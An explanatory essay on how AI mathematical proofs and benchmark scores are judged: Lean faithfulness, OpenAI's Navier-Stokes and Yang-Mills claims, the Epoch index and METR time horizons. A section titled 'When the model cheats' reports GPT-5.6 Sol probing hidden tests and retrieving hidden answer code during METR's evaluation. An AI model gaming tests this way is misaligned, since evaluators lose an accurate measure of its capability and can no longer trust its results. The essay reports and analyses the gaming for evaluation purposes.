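A machine can check Astra's two proofs, so their correctness is not in doubt. But two successes alone are weak evidence that Astra is better than any particular rival. If Astra and Sol were equally able, each would be equally likely to be the one that solved a problem only one of them solved, so Astra would solve both problems one time in four. With five equally able models, the same model would solve both one time in five.

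The repeat attempts are much better evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom report that Astra solved these two problems again in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300. If Sol were as reliable on them, and two of these ten attempts (eight by Astra and two by Sol) failed, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that both failures were Sol's. This calculation treats the two problems as equally hard and ignores some changes to Astra's setup between attempts, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. The same calculation applies to each of the other three models. On a first look, Bloom thought that the six disproofs of the colouring conjecture contained three distinct arguments, so Astra wasn't just finding the same one again.

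The size of Astra's lead remains very uncertain. Its two successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate on problems like these of about 0.4% to 10%, while a model that solved none could have a true rate as high as 4%. The results also don't rank the other four models, because a test that is too hard hides differences as much as a saturated one does. Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 and may well be better at research mathematics, but both failed every problem, so the test can't show it, however accurate the checking is.

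Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability, because a model might find the right argument but reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean. This is more likely if the model first has to rebuild results that the library lacks.

The score also depends on the model's prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch used Sol's, and Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. In the same run, Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". At Astra's actual prices this cost $405, so Epoch didn't count it. If Astra had cost the same as Sol, the proof would have counted as its third success. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems in all, but those attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the scored run.

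Other people and models have since worked on the same problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Those solutions may end up in future models' training data, so Epoch can exclude the solved problems when it compares those models. Excluding all 17 would leave 51 problems, and every model tested by 29 October has scored zero on those.

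## What a machine check leaves to human judgement

When the Lean kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes its formal statement. People must still judge whether that statement is the one they meant, whether the result is new, whether it matters, and whether anyone understands the proof. These questions became urgent in autumn 2026, when OpenAI announced hundreds of mathematical results within two months. A judge who ranks models by counting checked proofs may count proofs of the wrong theorem unless she knows that the formal statements match the intended ones. The novelty and importance of the results, and whether anyone understands the proofs, affect what she can conclude from her count about a model's ability to do research.

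### Whether the statement is the intended one

A formal statement is faithful if it says the same thing as the informal claim it stands for. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of an unfaithful one on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

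`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake does little harm, because Lean will never accept a proof of the statement.

A slip that makes the statement easier is more dangerous. Suppose someone excluded zero but by mistake covered only the case a = b. The statement would then be true and fairly easy to prove, because 2aⁿ = cⁿ would require the nth root of 2 to be a fraction, and it isn't one. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think a model had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A model is also more likely to prove a weakened statement than the real one, so such slips tend to be more common among successful proofs than among failed attempts.

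An AI-generated Lean proof of Erdős problem 124 reportedly settled an easier reading of the question than the one mathematicians had in mind. Lean's kernel accepted the proof because it did establish the statement as written.

Checking a statement for faithfulness can take a few minutes or many days, depending on how many definitions it needs. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains many standard definitions that human experts have checked, but anything missing has to be written from scratch. Stating one of OpenAI's October results, about the zeta function that governs how prime numbers are spread out, takes only nine lines on top of Mathlib (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), while Buzzard's examples are much longer.

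| Statement | Lean text to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's zeta function result | 9 lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | over 10,000 lines |

The definitions for the classification are scattered through more than 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library. They cover the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, although experts had told Quanta Magazine that they were satisfied with the work. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's program proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if the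 list had an extra group, the theorem would still be true, though slightly weaker, and a proof would still pass.

Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't comment on the work until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few judges have access to a machine like that, so most will rely on someone else's word that a very long proof passed. They also rely on Lean itself, and Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through.

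### The Navier–Stokes claim, September 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI said it can. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

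OpenAI therefore had two proofs, one in prose and one in Lean, and described the second as a formalization of the results in the first. On 6 October, three mathematicians published a comparison that found they didn't match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a small example of how this can happen. They wanted to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

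is never negative when x ≥ −1, and they wrote a deliberately wrong proof based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 that product is −1, but p(0) is 1.) They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true and the formal proof was valid, but the proof they had submitted was still wrong.

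The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work are harder to see. In one step, the paper has to undo a derivative and show that the result is still smooth. It treats the function as a sum of waves, one with frequency |k| for each pair k of whole numbers. If the function has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Undoing the derivative can weaken this decay by one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result weakens it by another m. This leaves |k|^−3, which has a finite sum over all the pairs. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives, which leaves |k|^−4, so it proves less than the paper claims.

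By this count, the paper's four extra derivatives are enough, so the mismatch doesn't point to a mistake in the paper. But it does mean the Lean check doesn't support the paper's own estimate. In a second example, the Lean version has a different bound on the pressure and a different argument for it.

According to Bastounis and colleagues, a model would produce such mismatches because it keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts the code as a proof of the theorem. The kernel checks only that code, not the prose proof, so a version that repairs or replaces the original argument passes just as well as a faithful one. If the original argument is wrong, the model can pass only by replacing it.

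Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether any given computer program will stop, which no method can do for every program. This rules out a translator that is perfect on every possible text. But neither the proof nor two detailed examples from one paper show how often a good translator fails on the papers mathematicians actually write.

The study doesn't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the study's three authors, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, a judge who only counts solved problems can still count this one, but a mathematician who wants to use an estimate from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

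There was also a dispute over whether OpenAI had worked on the right problem. OpenAI's flow breaks down under a carefully designed external force, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that on 18 September three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without such a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem for the equations was not.

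The official problem statement, written in 2000, explicitly allows a force. Diego Córdoba, who had spent years developing this approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends the choice by arguing that every known fluid is under some external force. Critics reply that nothing in nature would apply the particular force in OpenAI's proof. Comparing the Lean code with the official wording couldn't settle this dispute, because the wording allowed a version of the problem that many mathematicians found less interesting.

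### The October manuscripts

On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said it had more results waiting from the same model, which had resolved over 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached some leading mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. The group, AGMAI, has nine members, who are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

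AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release AI-generated mathematical results, received over 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use, then explains how to release results if they continue. This advice starts from the long-standing norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. With AI, the person who enters the prompt may be unable to do any of these.

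On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the group's recommendations and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It also reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, a figure that matters a great deal for judging the model. The 372 are about 9% of that total. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions therefore cover roughly 6% of the problems tried.

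Leech and colleagues call the rate "insanely impressive" but point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Such a rate depends on which problems a company chooses to count. Even a perfect check of every solution wouldn't show whether a competitor's model would have solved more of the same 4,000 problems.

Many of the solutions didn't have a complete check. By Buzzard's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. The first figure includes code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, which was the case for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive, and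 he stresses that OpenAI never claimed the code always covered the main result.

Counting certificates without reading them could put models in the wrong order. Suppose model A has 100 certificates and model B has 90. If 13% of A's certificates, the share Buzzard found, cover only a lesser result and all of B's cover the main theorem, B leads 90 to 87.

OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. By 10 October it had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. Some of the papers depend on each other, so a mistake in one can affect others. The claimed solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which concerns equations with fractional solutions, runs to 62 pages and relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed.

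Reading all 722 manuscripts would take far longer than producing them did. First Proof needed about a day and a half of specialist time for each AI solution in June. At that rate, the manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 days, or about five working years. This is probably an underestimate, because some manuscripts are very long (the one on the zeta function is 199 pages). OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have since committed $15 million in funding and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

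Most of the formal statements have not yet been systematically checked for faithfulness. Buzzard said on 12 November that many of the papers had not yet been put through the tests he recommends, though he had no reason to think they would fail.

### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had already confirmed the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed it for any number. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held assumption that no algorithm can solve certain problems quickly. Hundreds of papers rely on this assumption. OpenAI published both manuscripts, and the scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined a group to examine the disproof, according to Engadget's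 *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

The third result was about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another of the Clay Institute's problems is to prove that the theory exists as a mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It left the release of the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists it had convened, chaired by David Gross.

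The most important task for Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) was to check that the Lean definitions and statements were faithful to the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 3 November, they reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were making this comparison. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the Lean code, about a million lines long. They withheld the prose proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand", as quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

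In a further statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues said that the formal theorem OpenAI had first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. This kind of slip is dangerous in practice because Lean would have accepted a proof of the weaker theorem. The committee found it because its members knew what properties a Yang–Mills theory must have. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten.

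Peter Woit, who writes about physics and mathematics on his Columbia University blog, thinks the announcement was still misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that Jaffe and Witten's description excludes what they call weak existence. A proof of weak existence shows that a series of better and better approximations has some limit, but establishes little about that limit. Woit says that OpenAI has proved only this, not the mass gap or anything comparable. The committee, by contrast, judged that the model had completed the first half of the problem. Woit and the committee can both accept all of the Lean code and still disagree about what it achieves.

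Woit also objects to OpenAI's description of a related result as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", physicists' theory of the known particles and forces. After the committee released the rest of the material, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the theory OpenAI constructed has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. He called the committee's assessments of this result and of one about the strong nuclear force highly incomplete.

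Critics had also attacked the committee for holding the proof back. Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that AGMAI called for its immediate release. Douglas and colleagues defend a short delay because it lets the people who check a result publish it with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that physicists should decide such policies in an open discussion. Until then, they will release whatever they receive, and on 25 November they published the remaining material, marked as unassessed.

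### Whether a result is new

A proof can be correct and faithful and still add nothing to what people know. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The wording suggested that the model had solved them itself. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, explained that "open" there only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Weil deleted the post.

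If someone had formalized all ten solutions, Lean would have accepted them, assuming the old papers were right. But finding scattered papers is a different capability from solving an open problem. It is still useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao considered literature searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics at the time. A judge who confuses finding a solution with solving the problem may rank a model with a good search tool above one that is better at proving things.

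Most results are partly new, and only someone who knows the earlier work can tell how much is new. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that with "ten Balabans", people would have finished the job by the 1990s. The committee found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI followed an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had laid out. It did so less than a day after two other mathematicians had used the same approach, with help from AI, to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids.

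The proofs were still hard. Many people had read Balaban's papers, but nobody else had finished his program. Turning a known method into a proof is evidence of a different ability than finding a new method, though, and the code alone doesn't show which the model did.

### Whether it matters

Counting solved problems treats them all as equally important, so someone still has to judge how important each one is. The problems OpenAI solved in October include 90 from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, but AI models drew up that list. Leech and colleagues therefore also assess some of the results individually, and their comments on the zeta function show how much a single result's score can vary.

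The zeta function has infinitely many zeros in a strip of the plane between 0 and 1, and their positions determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in the subject, is that they all lie on the line at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none lie to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, none lie to the left of 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin sliver that narrows as you go up. The result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8).

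Leech and colleagues call this unprecedented if true, and the mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. They quote the assessment "nothing much" for its originality, since the paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They also see no practical use for the result, because the fast algorithms it helps justify already worked well enough. A judge who wants a model to help her company would therefore hardly count the result, even though one who cares about depth would weight it very heavily.

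Witten calls the Yang–Mills proof a "very important milestone" but doubts it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory's predictions. He thinks a proof of the mass gap could be much more useful but guesses that it is still far off.

### Whether anyone can understand it

Within two weeks of the Navier–Stokes proof's release, mathematicians believed it was technically correct, but they had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford also found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the 166 pages.

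That September, Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could harm the subject. People chose the famous open problems largely because they expected to learn something by solving them. If a model solves one in a way that nobody can follow, people don't learn what they hoped to.

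People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many mathematics papers begin by assuming an unproved statement about the zeta function, and OpenAI's result proves some of those assumptions. Four other papers in the same release already cite it. An engineer who only needs to know that an algorithm always works can accept a machine-checked proof she has never read. Whether understanding should count when comparing models therefore depends on what the judge wants a model for.

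If the clarity of a proof should count when comparing models, people have to judge it, because Lean checks only whether the proof is correct. Suppose two models prove the same theorem, and one explains the key idea in three pages while the other buries it in 300. Both proofs pass, and only a reader can tell which model would make the better colleague. First Proof now scores exposition separately for this reason, but its readers are specialists.

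OpenAI seems to accept part of the criticism. It promised better explanations and citations in future releases and said it would fund workshops on major results. By late October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that outside experts could turn into scientific understanding. This description is fair, but it means people still have to do the slowest part of the work. Buzzard told a meeting of mathematicians in London on 29 October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times.

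### Tests for software

Programmers have used automatic checks for much longer than mathematicians have, and they expect some checks to miss things. A Lean proof covers every case of its statement, but most software tests cover only the cases someone thought to write down. Suppose a model has to fix a function that sorts names, and the test tries three lists. The model's fix might sort all three correctly and still put names with accents at the end of a longer list. A program that just returned the expected answers for those three lists would also pass.

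Tests can also be too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from real changes to open-source software. A test might require a particular error message that wasn't in the request. A model can pass it only by guessing the wording or by having seen the original fix in its training data, so a pass may reflect memory instead of skill.

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, asked maintainers of open-source projects whether they would accept AI-written patches (proposed changes to the code) that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. They have to read and repair the code for years, so they care about things tests rarely cover, such as whether the code is clear, whether it fits the rest of the project and whether it breaks something the tests don't check.

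Counting passed tests can therefore overstate how much useful work a model does. The tests could still rank two models correctly if maintainers reject about the same share of each model's passing code. The ranking is more likely to be wrong if one company has trained its model heavily to pass such tests and the other has trained for code that people want to keep.

### How much work can be stated formally

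Some of today's obstacles to formal checking are temporary. It takes over 10,000 lines to state the Hodge conjecture because Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions. Once experts have written and checked them, anyone can reuse them, and the statement may become as short as the one about the zeta function. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that subject experts guide how such libraries are built. The mathematicians want formal proof to supplement existing practice, though, not replace it.

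Formal methods also apply outside pure mathematics. Programmers can prove that software satisfies a precise specification for every possible input, which removes the main weakness of tests, that they check only some inputs. As with Wei's test cases, experts would write the specification once, and a machine could then check which models meet it without anyone having to read their work.

Sceptics think writing down what people want is often the hard part. The Yang–Mills committee needed five distinguished physicists to decide whether a theorem captured an idea that their field had used for decades, and most professional work starts with much vaguer ideas. One task in OpenAI's tests on paid work was to calculate the profit from a music tour. A program can check that the columns add up, but an accountant has to decide which costs belong to the tour. For a business plan or a legal strategy, even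 an expert may be unable to say in advance what a good answer would contain.

Even requirements that look simple can involve decisions that a proof can't settle. A company could ask for a formal proof that its payroll software never pays anyone twice for the same month. Before a model can prove this, someone has to decide whether a correction to last month's salary counts as a second payment. If that decision is wrong, the software can satisfy its specification and still fail to pay an employee what the company owes him.

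## Measuring progress when tests and graders fall behind

Most professional work has no formal specification, so the public record of AI progress consists mainly of test scores. People can check their impressions against those scores. If users see a plateau while the scores keep rising, either the users are missing improvements or the tests reward something that users don't need. To tell which, you have to know how the tests work and when they fail.

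### Whether GPT-5 was a plateau

The best-known disappointment is GPT-5, and Goedecke's essay starts with its cool reception in August 2025. He notes that the critic Gary Marcus has presented GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek as proof that progress has stalled. Goedecke's account of the public mood is one engineer's recollection, not a survey, and people who post about a launch may not be typical users.

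The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gives GPT-5 a score of 150. That number means little by itself. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains, Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Only the gaps between models are informative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, give these estimates on its original scale:

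| Model | Release | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 |

Four of the models on Marcus's list are in this table, and the last scores more than one unit higher than the first. The best score was rising by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5's lead of 0.14 over o3 equals about three months of progress. OpenAI had released o3 just under four months earlier, so by this measure GPT-5 was roughly on trend.

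This also makes GPT-5's reception weaker evidence for Goedecke's plateau argument. An o3 user would have noticed little change even if she could judge both models perfectly. The argument better explains the reaction of someone who had only used GPT-4o and still saw no improvement, because the gain from GPT-4o was six times as large. The index alone isn't conclusive, because companies work hard to raise the benchmark scores that go into it.

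### How the index combines tests

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. A question is hard if able students miss it, but judging which students are able requires knowing which questions are hard. A computer therefore searches for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the answers at once. In the simplest version, the log odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the players, and chess puzzles get Elo ratings the same way.

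Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. To fix the scale, the researchers gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. The formula then predicts 93.4% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande and 92.5% for o3, a gap of less than one point. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.6 and an α of 4, it predicts 55% and 41%. If that test's difficulty were 4.5, both models would score less than 0.1%. A test therefore separates two models well only if its difficulty is close to their capability.

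Item response theory can compare two models that haven't taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The company Artificial Analysis, by contrast, uses a plain average of ten benchmarks in its index, and in version 4.0 it replaced three that the top models had largely mastered, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Replacing tests can lower a model's average even though the model is the same. Item response theory can instead keep the old tests for comparing old models and add new ones for comparing new models.

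This method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and their data show where it fails. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. The ten best models were also within about 0.2 units of each other, or four months of progress, so a modest error could change their order.

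Many of the scores came from outside sources that had run different models with different software, which can change a score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software and 99.9% with another. If one company's model has only a score from the weaker software and a rival's has only a score from the stronger, the formula will treat the software's effect as an advantage of the rival's model.

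As evidence that the index works, Ho and colleagues point out that its rankings broadly match users' experience. That is a fair check for GPT-4 and GPT-5. It will be a poorer one for models that most users can't tell apart, and those are the models for which people most need an index. (Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the research, and two of the five authors worked there.)

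### How fast a hard test runs out

The index needs a steady supply of tests that the best models can't yet pass. FrontierMath Tier 4 was meant to stay that hard for a long time. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%.

Epoch had corrected the problems in between, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Across FrontierMath as a whole, 42% of problems had errors. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had errors and models failed all of those, a model that scored 5% overall would still have solved only about 9% of the sound problems.

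In log odds, the score went from −2.9 to 3.7. If Astra's successor improved by the same amount, the formula predicts that it would miss about one problem in 30,000. A successor that improved half as much would miss about one in 1,100. The corrected test has 43 problems, so both would probably get all of them right, and nobody could tell from their scores which had improved more.

Very hard tests are also less informative when they are new. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores are close to zero and contain little information. A test is most useful after scores rise above zero and before they approach the maximum, and for Tier 4 that period lasted barely a year.

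### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in human working time, which is easier to picture. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026.

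According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the process starts with people. Professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Finally, METR fits a curve:

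log(odds of success) = a − b log₂(t)

where t is the human time. The odds are even when t = 2^(a/b), and that value is the time horizon. Suppose the odds halve each time the task gets twice as long. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete one in three four-hour tasks and one in five eight-hour tasks.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model can do much better or worse on any one of them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

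METR can only place a model on this scale if the model fails some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR's 12-hour estimate for it had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up that winter or the jump was a statistical accident. Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, and METR calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

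Adding long tasks is expensive because someone has to do them. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had times from people who completed them for only five. It relied on estimates for the others. If an expert guesses that a task takes 20 hours when it takes 40, every model that completes it will look weaker than it is.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at all the cases in which a model had attempted a task several times. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these cases should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A seventh attempt at a task therefore adds little information to the first six.

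Nguyen and Fithian also asked whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal gains. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. When the two statisticians let the data determine that relationship instead, they found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

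Their criticism does not change the overall trend. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the rescaled result looked almost the same as METR's chart. So the ranking of the models seems sound, but some of the distances between them are misleading.

### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it retrieved hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

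| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for deciding whether to trust a model with a job. But the resulting figure may understate capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes is too generous. Leaving them out seems neutral, but it left little evidence because Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

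METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models. This approach is reasonable, but the past trend can't show whether a new model departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of that review and warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

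A less capable model might not have found these loopholes. A test can therefore become less informative as models improve, even before they can solve every problem in it without using loopholes.

### Longer and messier tasks

METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal credits The Information for these figures.

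The models did much worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI models, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. If models could write good tests for their successors, the supply of hard tests might keep up with the models, but for now people still have to write them.

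Critics had long said that METR's original tasks were too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human sample so small and unrepresentative, that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR accepts part of this. Its tasks don't involve other people and have clear criteria for success, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people grade the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. It also bases its human completion times on people new to the project, who are slower than people who already know it. But Witkin's objection is about what the chart predicts for jobs. If two models take the same contrived test, the one that completes longer tasks is still probably better at that kind of programming.

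Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the charts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. That is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from tidy tasks, but these data are less useful for tracking the models themselves, because employees may give a better model harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its improvement.

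One way to avoid a ceiling on scores is to give models a task that nobody can finish. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such task, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. A clock measures each improvement, so nobody has to grade the idea behind it. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1% gain in speed, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

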